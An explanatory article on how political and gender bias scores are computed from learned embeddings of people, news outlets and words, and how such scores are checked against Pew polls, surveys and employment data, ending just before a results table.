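# Bias scores for people and organisations in learned embeddings, and how they are checked against outside data

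## What is a bias score, and what does it mean to check one?

Machine-learning systems often represent words, people and organisations as lists of numbers called embeddings, which they learn from text or from records of online behaviour. Items that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. A bias score is a number that researchers compute from the embedding of a newspaper, an occupation or a social group to place it between two poles, such as Democratic and Republican, or male and female. "Bias" here means a leaning or an association, and does not by itself imply unfairness. Researchers check a bias score by comparing it with information from outside the embedding, usually a poll, a survey or an employment table.

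In *Social world knowledge*, Lotan and Minkov (2023) sampled 1.3 million US Twitter users and listed the accounts each of them followed. They kept the roughly 200,000 accounts that at least 350 of these users followed, and treated each as an entity, meaning a named person, organisation or community. From the follow lists alone, they learned an embedding of 100 numbers for each entity. They then reduced each news outlet's embedding to a single number, which they called its political orientation, with positive values for Republican and negative for Democratic. They ranked the outlets by this number and compared the ranking with polls by the Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation.

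### From follow lists to a score

The learning method comes from language research. A program called word2vec works through a large body of text and adjusts each word's numbers until they predict the neighbouring words well. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so they end up with similar numbers. Lotan and Minkov kept the method but replaced sentences with follow lists, so an entity's numbers are adjusted to predict which other entities the same user follows. The program is not given labels for which accounts are political. The numbers still reflect politics because people who follow one Republican politician tend to follow others, along with the outlets that Republicans like.

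What counts as similar therefore depends on the data. In Lotan and Minkov's SocialVec embeddings, the five entities nearest to Hillary Clinton are Elizabeth Warren, Michelle Obama, Planned Parenthood, the CNN journalist Jim Acosta and Cory Booker. In a rival set of embeddings learned from Wikipedia, Donald Trump is among the nearest five. The Wikipedia result also makes sense, since Clinton and Trump were candidates in the same election, but only the SocialVec result is much use for working out which party someone belongs to.

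In this work, the similarity of two embeddings means their cosine similarity. If each embedding is pictured as an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the arrows don't affect it.

To turn similarity into a score, the researcher picks an entity or word, called an anchor, to represent each end of the scale. Lotan and Minkov used the accounts of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and scored each outlet as its cosine similarity to Trump minus its cosine similarity to Obama. If embeddings had only two numbers, with Trump at (4, 1), Obama at (1, 4) and an outlet at (3, 2), the outlet's similarity would be 0.94 to Trump and 0.74 to Obama. Its score would be 0.20, a mild Republican leaning.

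With words, the anchors usually come in sets, such as "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* reports that "nurse", "librarian" and "housekeeper" fall on the female side of such a scale, and "carpenter", "mechanic" and "engineer" on the male side. The choice of anchors affects what the scale measures. Obama and Trump belong to different parties, but they also differ in race, age and how they first became famous, so subtracting one from the other does not isolate party.

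### Four things a score might measure

A bias score is simple to calculate, but knowing what it measures is harder. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of naming a convenient geometric quantity, most often cosine similarity, after a social concept without showing that the two match.

At a minimum, a bias score describes a pattern in the training data, such as which accounts the sampled users followed together or which words writers put near each other. Researchers usually want to infer more from it, such as what people believe about an entity, who its audience is, or a fact about the entity itself, like the slant of a newspaper's articles or the share of women in an occupation.

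The Wall Street Journal shows that an outlet's audience and content can lean in different directions. For *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 9,482 US adults about 30 news sources. It found that 16% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans regularly get news from the Journal, and that the Journal's average regular user is just to the left of the average American. To measure content, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, had online judges rate how favourably 10,502 political articles from 2013 treated each party. The Journal ranked as the third most right-leaning of fifteen outlets, behind Fox News and Breitbart. Budak and colleagues add that this fits conventional wisdom, which reflects what people believe about the Journal. The media-rating service AllSides, on its page *Wall Street Journal (News)*, rates the news section "Center" and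 rates the opinion pages separately.

Some of this disagreement may come from timing, and some from Budak and colleagues counting opinion pieces together with reporting. But these differences don't explain all of it. Budak and colleagues note that earlier automated methods, based on audiences and on which think tanks a newspaper cites, had also put the Journal on the left. A score learned from follow lists is most like the audience measures, so a researcher who reads it as a description of the Journal's articles could easily be wrong about which way they lean.

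*Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an even clearer example. Different outlets often print the same wire-service story word for word. A measure based on content gives every copy the same score, but one based on which party's supporters read the story gives the copies different scores because their readers differ.

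Another problem with audience measures is that they are only relative. Budak and colleagues point out that even a small difference in content could be enough to send Democrats to one outlet and Republicans to another. In their own ratings, the New York Times and Fox News were just 0.16 apart on a scale from −1 to 1.

Occupations raise the same issue, but they have no audience, so there are only three possible targets. *Gender bias in machine learning* compared labour statistics with gendered references in 43,368 texts. Most clerical workers are women, yet the texts referred to them disproportionately as men, with an odds ratio of 10.88 (a value of 1 would mean that the texts and the statistics had the same balance). A gender score learned from such texts could describe the writing accurately and still be wrong about the workforce.

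A gendered word can appear near a job title in a sentence that makes no claim about the occupation. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor". A program that counts gendered words near job titles records a male word near "doctor", although the sentence does not specify the doctor's sex.

Bias scores can also be checked against people's beliefs, which surveys measure directly. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 people about 57 labels, such as "secretary" and "nurse", using sliders with ranges such as "always male" to "always female". For some labels, belief is the only sensible target because there are no population data to compare with. For example, respondents estimated on average that 42.4% of thugs are black, aKfigure that no official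 count can confirm or correct.

### Bias as a leaning and bias as unfairness

In ordinary speech, "bias" is an accusation, and its technical meaning in the theory of testing is similar. Newsom (2025), in course slides on psychological measurement, describes a biased test as one whose scores are systematically too high or too low, usually for particular groups and usually with unfair results. A bias score need not involve error or unfairness. If an outlet scores 0.20 towards the Republican anchor, that number may be accurate, and it does not mean that anyone has been treated unfairly.

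Deciding whether a leaning is unfair takes a further judgement, which cannot be read from any embedding. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call fairness an essentially contested concept. They argue that many apparent disputes over fairness formulas are really about what fairness means.

Wrong scores can still do harm once somebody acts on them. Lotan and Minkov suggest looking for accounts close to known extremist accounts to find hate speech and fake news. An outlet wrongly placed near them would fall under suspicion because of the other accounts its followers follow. Groups of people can be harmed less directly. Joseph and Morgan point out that embeddings feed into other programs, including ones that label people as worthy of a job or not. A false or stereotyped association can then count against applicants who had nothing to do with the texts it came from. An accurate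 record of a stereotype can do the same damage, so a score that matches outside data well is not necessarily safe to use.

### Reference data, and why "ground truth" is often too strong

Reference data are independent data that researchers use to check a score. Many papers call them "ground truth", which suggests that the score is wrong whenever the two differ. There are at least two reasons to be wary of the phrase.

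One problem is that reference data may not measure what the score is meant to measure. Lotan and Minkov list the Pew polls as ground truth for the political bias of news sources, but those polls rank outlets by the party and ideology of their audiences. Pew Research Center states that its 2025 study does not categorise content. Similarly, *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* uses the demographics of 143 occupations as "ground-truth data" for occupational stereotypes. A table of who holds which job does not record what people think, though it is reasonable to expect stereotypes to follow the workforce to some degree. Question wording also affects what a survey measures. In 2019, Pew asked people where they had got political and election news in the past week, while in 2025 it asked where they regularly get news, and it warns against comparing the two surveys directly.

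The other reason is noise in the ratings. Braghieri and colleagues hired two expert raters to judge the slant of 3,759 articles. Their ratings correlated at only 0.56, which rose to 0.72 after a research assistant settled the cases where the experts disagreed about direction. This noise limits how well any method can do. If two equally noisy ratings correlate at *r*, even a perfect measure of the true slant would correlate with their average at only √(2*r*/(1+*r*)), which is 0.91 when *r* is 0.72. The language model that Braghieri and colleagues trained reached 0.76, or 84% of that maximum.

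### Two measures of agreement

Most of these comparisons end in a correlation, and two kinds are in common use. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line. Rank correlation (Spearman's version is the usual one) throws away the values, keeps only the order, and measures how far the two orders agree. Both run from −1 to 1. Here is an invented example with five outlets, one poll and two scoring methods:

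| Outlet | Poll | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| B | −0.9 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Pearson correlation with poll | | 0.73 | 0.998 |
| Rank correlation with poll | | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Method X puts the outlets in the right order, so its rank correlation is perfect. But it places D next to the centre and E far to the right, although the poll has them almost level, and this lowers its Pearson correlation. Method Y gets the distances nearly right but swaps two pairs of near neighbours, so four outlets are each one place out. Spearman's formula for rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference in rank and *n* is the number of items, so Method Y scores 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. Which method is better depends on whether the user cares about order or distance.

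Rank correlation penalises any change of order, however small the gap between scores. Lotan and Minkov, who report rank correlations, notice that several outlets in their data are almost tied, but they mistakenly attribute this weakness to Pearson correlation and warn that Pearson would be too sensitive. Joseph and Morgan use Pearson correlation to define accuracy across a set of labels. The two kinds of figure should not be compared directly, because they can differ even for the same model and the same articles. Braghieri and colleagues, for example, get a Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a rank correlation of 0.71.

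Shifting every score by the same amount changes neither correlation, but it can change which party an outlet appears to favour. For example, adding 0.4 to every Method Y score would make all five outlets count as Republican. This matters whenever someone reads the sign of a score as a party label.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or changes a detail that shouldn't matter. The reference data can be unreliable just as easily as the score. In AllSides' blind surveys, where people rate articles without knowing the source, respondents rated the Wall Street Journal's news section "Lean Left" (−2.76) in August 2023 and "Center" (0.33) in February 2025. AllSides suspected that the 2023 survey happened to include left-leaning pieces, and kept its "Center" rating.

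Validity is the degree to which a measurement measures what its users say it does. A highly reliable score can still be invalid. For example, a score based on an outlet's followers might come out the same every time and still be a poor guide to what the outlet publishes. Agreement with reference data is evidence of validity, but the score and the reference data can share a fault. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity detector that matches human judgements because the humans and the detector both mistake African American dialect for toxic language.

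Reliability is much easier to demonstrate than agreement with an independent measure of the same concept. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of social concepts. By their coding, 11 papers gave rigorous evidence of reliability, but only one gave rigorous evidence of such agreement. Another 12 gave partial or indirect evidence of it.

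## How is a score for a person or organisation computed?

Lotan and Minkov's scores for news outlets depend on choices they made when learning the embeddings from follow lists and when picking the anchors.

### From follow lists to embeddings

Lotan and Minkov started with a collection of tweets that more than 10 million people had posted in 2015. They randomly sampled users who were in the United States and wrote in English, and in early 2020 they downloaded the list of accounts that each one followed. The preprint *SocialVec* (Lotan and Minkov, 2021) gives the sample size as 1.265 million users, who followed 90.4 million different accounts in total. Most of those accounts had too few followers in the sample for a program to learn much about them, so the researchers applied their cut-off of 350 followers, about 0.03% of the sample. This left 201,247 entities. The median user followed 526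 accounts, of which 108 were entities.

In training, a user who follows A, B and C gives the program six predictions to practise on: B and C from A, A and C from B, and A and B from C. This is the "skip-gram" version of word2vec, and training aims to make the following quantity as small as possible:

Loss = −Σ log P(*j* | *i*), summed over all users and over all pairs of different entities *i* and *j* that the same user follows

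To calculate the probability P(*j* | *i*), the program keeps two lists of numbers for each entity: a target vector *t*, which it uses when predicting from the entity, and a context vector *c*, which it uses when predicting the entity. It multiplies *t*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ number by number and adds up the results, which gives their dot product, *t*ᵢ·*c*ⱼ. The higher the dot product, the more probable the pair:

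P(*j* | *i*) = exp(*t*ᵢ·*c*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*t*ᵢ·*c*ₖ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all 201,247 entities, and the program would have to recompute it for billions of pairs. Negative sampling avoids this. For each real pair, the program draws 20 other entities at random and learns to tell the real companion from the random ones. In place of the probability above, it maximises

log σ(*t*ᵢ·*c*ⱼ) + Σ log σ(−*t*ᵢ·*c*ₖ), summed over the 20 random entities *k*

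where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term pushes the dot product up for accounts that someone really follows together, and the second pushes it down for random pairs. Because the program draws popular accounts more often, Obama's account frequently turns up among the random ones. Sharing followers with Obama therefore counts for little unless an account shares more of them than Obama's popularity would lead one to expect.

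Word2vec normally keeps only the target vectors after training. Two entities have similar target vectors if their followers tend to follow the same other entities, even when few people follow both. Two rival conservative radio hosts could therefore have similar vectors because their audiences follow the same politicians.

In the loss as written, a user who follows *n* entities contributes *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, so users who follow many entities have far more influence than others. The median user contributes 11,556 pairs, while someone who follows 1,000 entities contributes 999,000, about as many as 86 median users combined. According to the preprint, Lotan and Minkov discarded users who followed more than 1,000 accounts, assuming that these people were not selective. This partly limits the imbalance. The journal version's description of training does not mention this step, so anyone repeating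 the work would have to decide whether to include it.

### From embeddings to a score

As a formula, the score of an outlet *n*, with Trump as the anchor *R* and Obama as the anchor *D*, is

PO(*n*) = Sim(*R*, *n*) − Sim(*D*, *n*)

Sim is cosine similarity, and PO stands for political orientation. Suppose each embedding had two numbers and a length of 1, so that the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product. Put Trump at (1, 0), Obama at (0.6, 0.8) and an outlet at (0.8, 0.6). The outlet's similarity is 0.80 to Trump and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 to Obama. Its score is 0.80 − 0.96 = −0.16, which puts it on the Democratic side.

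If we replace Obama with another Democrat, at (0, 1), the outlet's similarity to Trump is still 0.80, but its similarity to the Democratic anchor is now 0.60, so its score becomes +0.20. The score has moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side, although the outlet's embedding and its followers' behaviour are the same.

A score of zero therefore means that an outlet is equally similar to the two chosen anchors, not that it is neutral. A different pair of anchors would move the zero point. *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings*, however, takes a zero on its gender scale to suggest neutrality. Lotan and Minkov read the sign of their score as a party label. Their labels mostly agree with Pew's polls, but they tested this only with Obama and Trump as anchors and for a particular set of outlets, so it would need checking again for other anchors.

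The anchors also determine the range of possible scores. For embeddings of length 1, no score can exceed the distance between the two anchors, which is 0.89 in the first version of the example and 1.41 in the second. A score of 0.20 from one pair of anchors therefore can't be compared directly with 0.20 from another. Changing an anchor can also reorder the outlets, because it changes the direction along which they are compared.

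### What else separates Obama from Trump

Race is probably the most serious of the other differences between the two men, because SocialVec embeddings contain a lot of information about it. In a separate experiment, Lotan and Minkov averaged the embeddings of the entities each user follows and trained a classifier on these averages to predict the user's traits. They measured success by AUC, which for party is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen Republican a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democrat, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier reached 0.80 for party, 0.89 for gender and 0.95 for whether a user was white or African American.

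Some of that gap may come from the labels, which crowd workers assigned after looking at people's profiles and tweets. Party is probably harder to judge that way than race. Even so, a scale that runs from a Black Democrat to a white Republican is likely to reflect both race and party. An outlet with many Black followers could score as Democratic partly because of its followers' race, not only because of how they vote. Since most Black Americans support the Democrats, a poll of the outlet's audience might match the score anyway.

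People also used the two accounts differently. In 2020 Obama had the most followed account on Twitter and Trump had the fourth most followed. Trump was the sitting president, so journalists and opponents had reasons to follow him other than support. Obama was out of office and probably had many followers with little interest in politics.

### Several anchor pairs

One remedy is to choose several anchors for each end. The researcher matches each Republican anchor with a Democratic one, subtracts the second embedding from the first, and averages the *m* differences:

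*g* = (1/*m*) Σ (*R*ᵢ − *D*ᵢ)

An outlet's score is the projection of its embedding *n* on *g*, which is *n*·*g* divided by the length of *g*. It measures how far the embedding extends in the direction of *g*. Suppose the first number in each embedding reflected party and the second reflected fame. If one pair differs by (1, 0.8) and another by (1, −0.6), the average, *g*, is (1, 0.1), which is nearly all party. Averaging works only if the unwanted differences vary from pair to pair. If every Republican anchor were more famous than the matching Democrat, fame would remain in the score.

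Many studies skip the pairing and subtract one average similarity from another. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, give the usual formula for an item *x* and two sets of anchor words *A* and *B*:

Bias(*x*) = mean of cos(*x*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*x*, *b*) over *B*

When all the embeddings have length 1, this ranks items in the same order as projection on the averaged difference. In the single-pair example, with Trump at (1, 0) and Obama at (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (0.4, −0.8). Its dot product with the outlet is 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16, the same score as before. Projection then divides every score by the length of the difference, which leaves their order unchanged.

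Good pairs are easier to find for some subjects than for others. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter*, point out that "he" and "she" differ much as "waiter" and "waitress" do, but that political ideology is a continuous range with unclear extremes and no ready-made pairs. For race, researchers often use first names or surnames. *Anchoring race* compared different sets of names in embeddings learned from Google News, South African news and Wikipedia. Sub-Saharan African names paired with European names gave scales that were more stable than those from the other categories and matched human ratings best. American names transferred less well between sets of embeddings.

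Researchers can also fit the direction to outside measurements instead of using anchors. Plisiecki, Leniarska and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD*, use a method that estimates the direction in which the meaning of people's texts changes as a measured characteristic of those people increases. This avoids the arbitrary choice of two famous names. But the researcher has used the outside measurements to build the scale, so agreement with them is no longer an independent check.

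### WEAT: comparing two groups

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, scores the difference between two groups of items. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant". WEAT needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. It starts with the same difference of average similarities for each target word:

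*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

The effect size compares the two groups of targets:

*d* = [mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*] / standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y* together

Lotan and Minkov's score is *s* with one anchor in each set. WEAT adds the comparison between groups and a significance test. The test splits the target words into two groups of the same size in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one between the original groups.

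Suppose two conservative outlets have *s* values of 0.3 and 0.1, and two liberal outlets have −0.1 and −0.3. The group means differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so *d* is 1.79. If all four values were ten times smaller, the difference and the standard deviation would shrink equally, and *d* would still be 1.79. A large effect size therefore shows that the two groups barely overlap, not that the associations are strong. There are only six ways to split four outlets into two pairs, so the *p*-value can't be lower than 1/6.

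The effect size *d* also can't exceed 2 when the groups are the same size, because the difference between the groups adds to the standard deviation it is divided by. Caliskan and colleagues found a value of 1.81, near this maximum, when they tested whether male names lie closer to career words and female names closer to family words. The corresponding test on people had an effect size of 0.72, but they warn that the two figures can't be interpreted in the same way, since the "subjects" in WEAT are words.

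Later authors have raised other problems. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and others proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) cautions that an effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors happen to be distributed. *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models* objects that the test is not robust and needs two groups defined in advance. Because of this requirement, WEAT can test whether tabloids as a group lean further right than broadsheets, but it cannot score a single newspaper such as the Daily Mail.

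Caliskan and colleagues therefore devised a second measure for single items, which divides *s* by the standard deviation of the item's similarities to all the attribute words. This measure needs a reasonable number of attribute words. With only one on each side, the standard deviation is always the same fraction of the difference between the two similarities, so every item would get one of two values that differ only in sign.

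### Scores from simple counts

Researchers can also compute a score without embeddings, from counts of which things occur together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(*x*, *A*) = log [P(*x*, *A*) / (P(*x*) P(*A*))]

The bias score is PMI(*x*, *A*) − PMI(*x*, *B*). The overall frequency of *x* cancels out, which leaves

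Bias(*x*) = log [P(*x* | *A*) / P(*x* | *B*)]

This score is easy to interpret because it is the log of the ratio between two groups' follow rates. If 60 of 1,000 users who follow Trump but not Obama also follow an outlet, compared with 20 of 1,000 who follow Obama but not Trump, the ratio is 3 and the score is log 3. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) shows that the log of an odds ratio approximates this score, which makes it simple to calculate a margin of error. Here the odds ratio is 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.2. A cosine similarity does not come with a comparable interval.

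The same paper found that PMI performed about as well as embeddings in repeating two of Caliskan and colleagues' experiments, on how gender is linked with occupations and with names. PMI's main weakness is that it counts only direct co-occurrence. Unlike an embedding, it can't detect the similarity when an outlet's followers rarely follow either anchor but follow many of the same people as Trump's followers. Valentini and colleagues found that, unlike embedding-based scores, PMI scores don't clearly depend on word frequency, though they become noisy for rare words.

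### When the two poles are not equally informative

Subtracting one similarity from another treats the two ends of a scale as opposites, which they may not be. An outlet with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 gets the same score as one with 0.2 and 0.0, although the first is close to both anchors and the second is close to neither. If outlets vary a lot in their similarity to Trump but hardly at all in their similarity to Obama, the ranking will mostly reflect closeness to Trump. Reporting the two similarities separately would show this.

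Unequal group sizes can also make one pole look stronger than it is. Lotan and Minkov used PMI to find the accounts most typical of each party's supporters among 1,790 Twitter users with party labels. The top Republican account, the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A, had a PMI of 1.15, while the top Democratic account, the rapper Bryson Tiller, had 0.35. This difference makes Republicans' tastes look much more distinctive.

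Because 76% of the labelled users were Democrats, an account's Democratic PMI cannot exceed −log 0.76, the value it would have if all its followers were Democrats. The published figures imply base-2 logarithms, which makes this limit 0.40 and the Republican limit 2.06. The PMIs also imply that about 97% of Tiller's followers in the dataset were Democrats and about 53% of Chick-fil-A's were Republicans. Taking the difference between an account's two PMIs removes the effect of group size. By that measure Tiller's following is more partisan than Chick-fil-A's, the reverse of what the separate PMIs suggest. Democrats were roughly ten times as likely as Republicans to follow Tiller, and Republicans were about 3.6 times as likely as Democrats to follow Chick-fil-A.

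### Ideal-point models

Long before word2vec, political scientists used politicians' voting records to place them on a left–right scale. An ideal point is a position on such a scale. *Ideology Detection for Twitter Users with Heterogeneous Types of Links* (2016) notes that we can regard ideal points as embeddings, usually with only one number each.

Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, estimated ideal points from who follows whom on Twitter. The model assumes that people prefer to follow political accounts close to their own position, since attention is limited and hearing opposing views can be unpleasant. The probability that user *i* follows account *j* is

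P(*i* follows *j*) = σ(αⱼ + βᵢ − γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)²)

where θᵢ is the user's position and φⱼ is the account's, so the probability falls as the distance between them grows. The number γ controls how steeply it falls. The other two terms deal with fame and enthusiasm: αⱼ is higher for accounts that everyone tends to follow, and βᵢ is higher for users who follow a lot of politicians.

For example, suppose γ = 1 and βᵢ = 0, with a user at position 0 and two politicians at position 1, one obscure (α = 0) and one famous (α = 2). The user follows the obscure politician with probability σ(−1) = 0.27 and the famous one with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The model can account for the difference by fame alone and leave both politicians at the same position. SocialVec has no separate term for popularity and relies on its random draws to compensate.

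SocialVec and Barberá's method also introduce politics at different stages. SocialVec learns from all kinds of popular accounts, and the anchors define a political direction afterwards. Barberá started by choosing 318 political accounts in the United States, including legislators, media outlets and journalists, and then used 301,537 active users who followed at least three of them. Barberá points out that the choice of accounts determines what the scale means, because the main division in a model of the whole network might have nothing to do with politics.

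The zero point is arbitrary here too, because adding the same amount to every θ and φ leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Swapping left and right also leaves them unchanged. Researchers therefore have to set the zero point and the direction by convention, for instance by fixing one liberal legislator at −1 and one conservative at +1. On Barberá's scale, zero is the average user in the sample, and most of those users were liberal.

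Barberá compared the scores of 231 members of Congress with scores based on their votes. The correlation was 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate, but most of that comes from the gap between the parties. Within each party, it was 0.55 for Republicans and 0.61 for Democrats, so the model was much better at separating the parties than at ordering their members. It was also less accurate for some European parties. For example, it placed Germany's Die Linke closer to the centre than experts did, perhaps because European politics does not fit on a single scale as easily.

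### Learning a separate number for politics from text

Xiao and colleagues instead use a program that gives each name or hashtag in tweets an ordinary embedding plus one extra number, its political score. The program is trained to balance three tasks, using more than a million tweets by politicians.

The first task is the usual skip-gram one of predicting nearby words. In the second, the program predicts the party of the politician who wrote a tweet by averaging the political scores of the tweet's names and hashtags, giving more weight to informative ones such as "pro-choice" than to ones such as "plan". In the third, a second program is trained to predict the party from the ordinary part of the embedding, and the first program is trained to make that prediction fail. This pushes political information into the extra number. There are no anchors, and zero separates tweets that the program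 classes as Democratic from those it classes as Republican.

The full version identified the party of 99% of politicians' accounts from tweets it had not seen in training. The figure was 86% for accounts that did not belong to politicians. Xiao and colleagues assume that every tweet by a politician reflects the politician's party, which gives some terms odd scores. For example, #va10, the hashtag for a congressional district in Virginia, came out as one of the most conservative terms, partly because of tweets about a forum that local Republicans had hosted.

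A score of this kind also reflects the people who mention a name, and they may oppose the person or organisation it refers to. The term #trumpcare was among the most liberal in the data because Democrats used it to attack a Republican health plan. But in data on who follows whom, closeness to Trump usually suggests support. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work based on follows and retweets separated news outlets more clearly than their text-based method did.

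Text can also supply scores for individual writers. *POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) gives each author a private marker in a language model, learns an embedding for that marker, and projects it onto scales made from word lists. It tests each score for significance, correcting for the number of tests. On an extremist forum, the method found strong associations between authors and lists of slurs, and a drift to the right over time. It measures how people write, so someone who quotes slurs to condemn them could be hard to distinguish from someone who uses them.

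### Why Wikipedia and Wikidata may miss the audience

Lotan and Minkov also applied their scoring formula to two existing sets of embeddings that contain many of the same people and organisations. One of these, Wikipedia2Vec, runs word2vec on Wikipedia articles. It also learns to use each linked entity to predict the words around the link and the entity's neighbours in Wikipedia's network of links. An outlet's embedding therefore reflects how Wikipedia's editors describe the outlet and which pages they connect it to.

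Wikidata is a database of facts, such as that the country of Fox News is the United States. Lotan and Minkov used embeddings from a method called TransE, which treats each relation, such as "country", as a movement from one entity to another. TransE adjusts the embeddings so that "Fox News" plus "country" lands close to "United States". Entities with many of the same facts end up near each other.

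An entity's nearest neighbours can look strange to anyone expecting social similarity. The five entities nearest to the drug company Pfizer in the Wikidata embeddings include Cisco and Bank of America, probably because all three have been in the Dow Jones share index. Hillary Clinton's nearest neighbours include John Quincy Adams, who died in 1848 but had also been secretary of state.

Neither source records who reads, watches or follows an outlet. Fox News and its liberal rival MSNBC are both American cable news channels that cover the same politicians, so they share many facts and links even though their audiences differ. Some political information is included, since Wikipedia articles often describe an outlet as conservative or liberal, but it is mixed in with everything else editors write.

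The anchors are a further problem because Obama and Trump have both been president, so they have a lot in common in an encyclopedia. The more similar two anchors are, the less scores can vary. If their cosine similarity were 0.9, no outlet could score above 0.45 in either direction. The remaining difference between Obama and Trump may reflect his ties to Chicago and Trump's New York property business more than their parties. In Lotan and Minkov's comparison, both sets of embeddings matched the polls far less well than SocialVec did.

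## How closely do scores for news outlets match opinion polls?

Lotan and Minkov's main evidence that their scores for news outlets reflect politics is that the scores agree with two Pew polls, from 2014 and 2019. The strength of that evidence depends on whom Pew asked, what it asked them, and how it turned the answers into a ranking.

### The two polls

Pew Research Center's *Political Polarization & Media Habits* (2014) describes the first poll. Pew interviewed 10,013 adults in early 2014 by dialling random landline and mobile numbers, and 5,338 of them agreed to join a survey panel. In March and April, 2,901 panel members answered an online questionnaire about 36 news sources. Pew left out people who did not use the internet, who made up 11% of adults. It also gave more weight to answers from groups that responded less often, so that the sample matched the population in age, sex, education,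 race, region and party. This weighting matters because the response rate was only 3.6% after counting refusals at every stage.

Panel members had already answered ten questions about their political values on subjects such as the size of government, immigration and homosexuality. Pew used their answers to place each person on a scale from consistently liberal to consistently conservative. An outlet's position is the average position of everyone who had got political news from it in the past week. Pew didn't place ThinkProgress, Daily Kos, Mother Jones or The Ed Schultz Show, because too few respondents had used them.

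Jurkowitz, Mitchell and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Media Polarization and the 2020 Election*, report the second poll, which Pew carried out in October and November 2019. In it, 12,043 members of the panel answered questions about 30 sources. Pew had recruited some members by telephone between 2014 and 2017, and others from 2018 onwards through a random sample of home addresses. The poll also covered people without internet access, because Pew lent them tablets.

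The 2019 ranking uses a different scale. Pew gave each respondent a number from 1 (very conservative Republican) to 9 (very liberal Democrat), based on their self-described party and ideology. Independents who leaned towards a party counted with that party, and people with no leaning got a 5. Pew then averaged these numbers for each outlet's users.

Pew recruited everyone in the 2014 poll by telephone, and it based the 2019 ranking on party and self-described ideology, not on the ten-question survey. Lotan and Minkov incorrectly say that Pew recruited people through random home addresses and used the ten questions for both polls.

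The change of scale between 2014 and 2019 could shift an outlet's position. A conservative Democrat scores 6 on the 2019 index, on the Democratic side of the middle, but could easily fall on the conservative side of the 2014 scale, which takes no account of party. Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster, is an example of an outlet whose audience was more clearly Democratic than liberal. In 2019, 9% of moderate and conservative Democrats had got political news from it in the past week, compared with 4% of liberal Democrats and 3% of Republicans.

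Some of the positions are also uncertain because they are averages over few people. Only 3% of the 2014 respondents, around 90 people, had got news from the Economist, whereas 1,089 had got news from Fox News. The 2019 poll was about four times as large, so even the Daily Caller, which 2% of respondents used, had an audience of around 240 in the poll.

### What an audience average tells us

Pew Research Center measured the political leaning of each outlet's audience rather than the slant of its content, and Fox News and Rush Limbaugh's radio show illustrate the difference. In 2014, 84% of consistent conservatives had got news from Fox in the past week and 43% from Limbaugh. Yet Pew placed Limbaugh's show much further right, because conservatives made up 83% of his audience and only 46% of Fox's. Many people with mixed or liberal views also watched Fox, which pulled its average towards the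 middle. These figures don't show whether Limbaugh's broadcasts were further right than Fox's, though they may well have been.

An average can also hide how varied an audience is, because an outlet with readers on both the left and right can have the same average position as one read only by moderates. In 2014, the Wall Street Journal's audience was on average very close to the typical respondent, but only 24% of its users had mixed views, compared with 36% of all respondents. The rest were spread fairly evenly to the left and right.

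Some people use news outlets they distrust. Jurkowitz and colleagues found that 24% of Republicans had got political news from CNN in the past week, and that 39% of those people distrusted it. They count towards CNN's audience as much as people who trust it do.

Lotan and Minkov's scores come from follow lists, so they describe an outlet's audience, as Pew's rankings do. Some agreement between the two is expected, because people who get their news from an outlet are more likely to follow it on Twitter. But agreement wasn't guaranteed, because the program did not count the Republicans and Democrats among an outlet's followers.

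### How well the rankings agree

Lotan and Minkov compared three sets of embeddings with each poll. In the table, the number of outlets is in brackets, and "correct side" is the share of outlets whose score and poll result were on the same side, Republican or Democratic.

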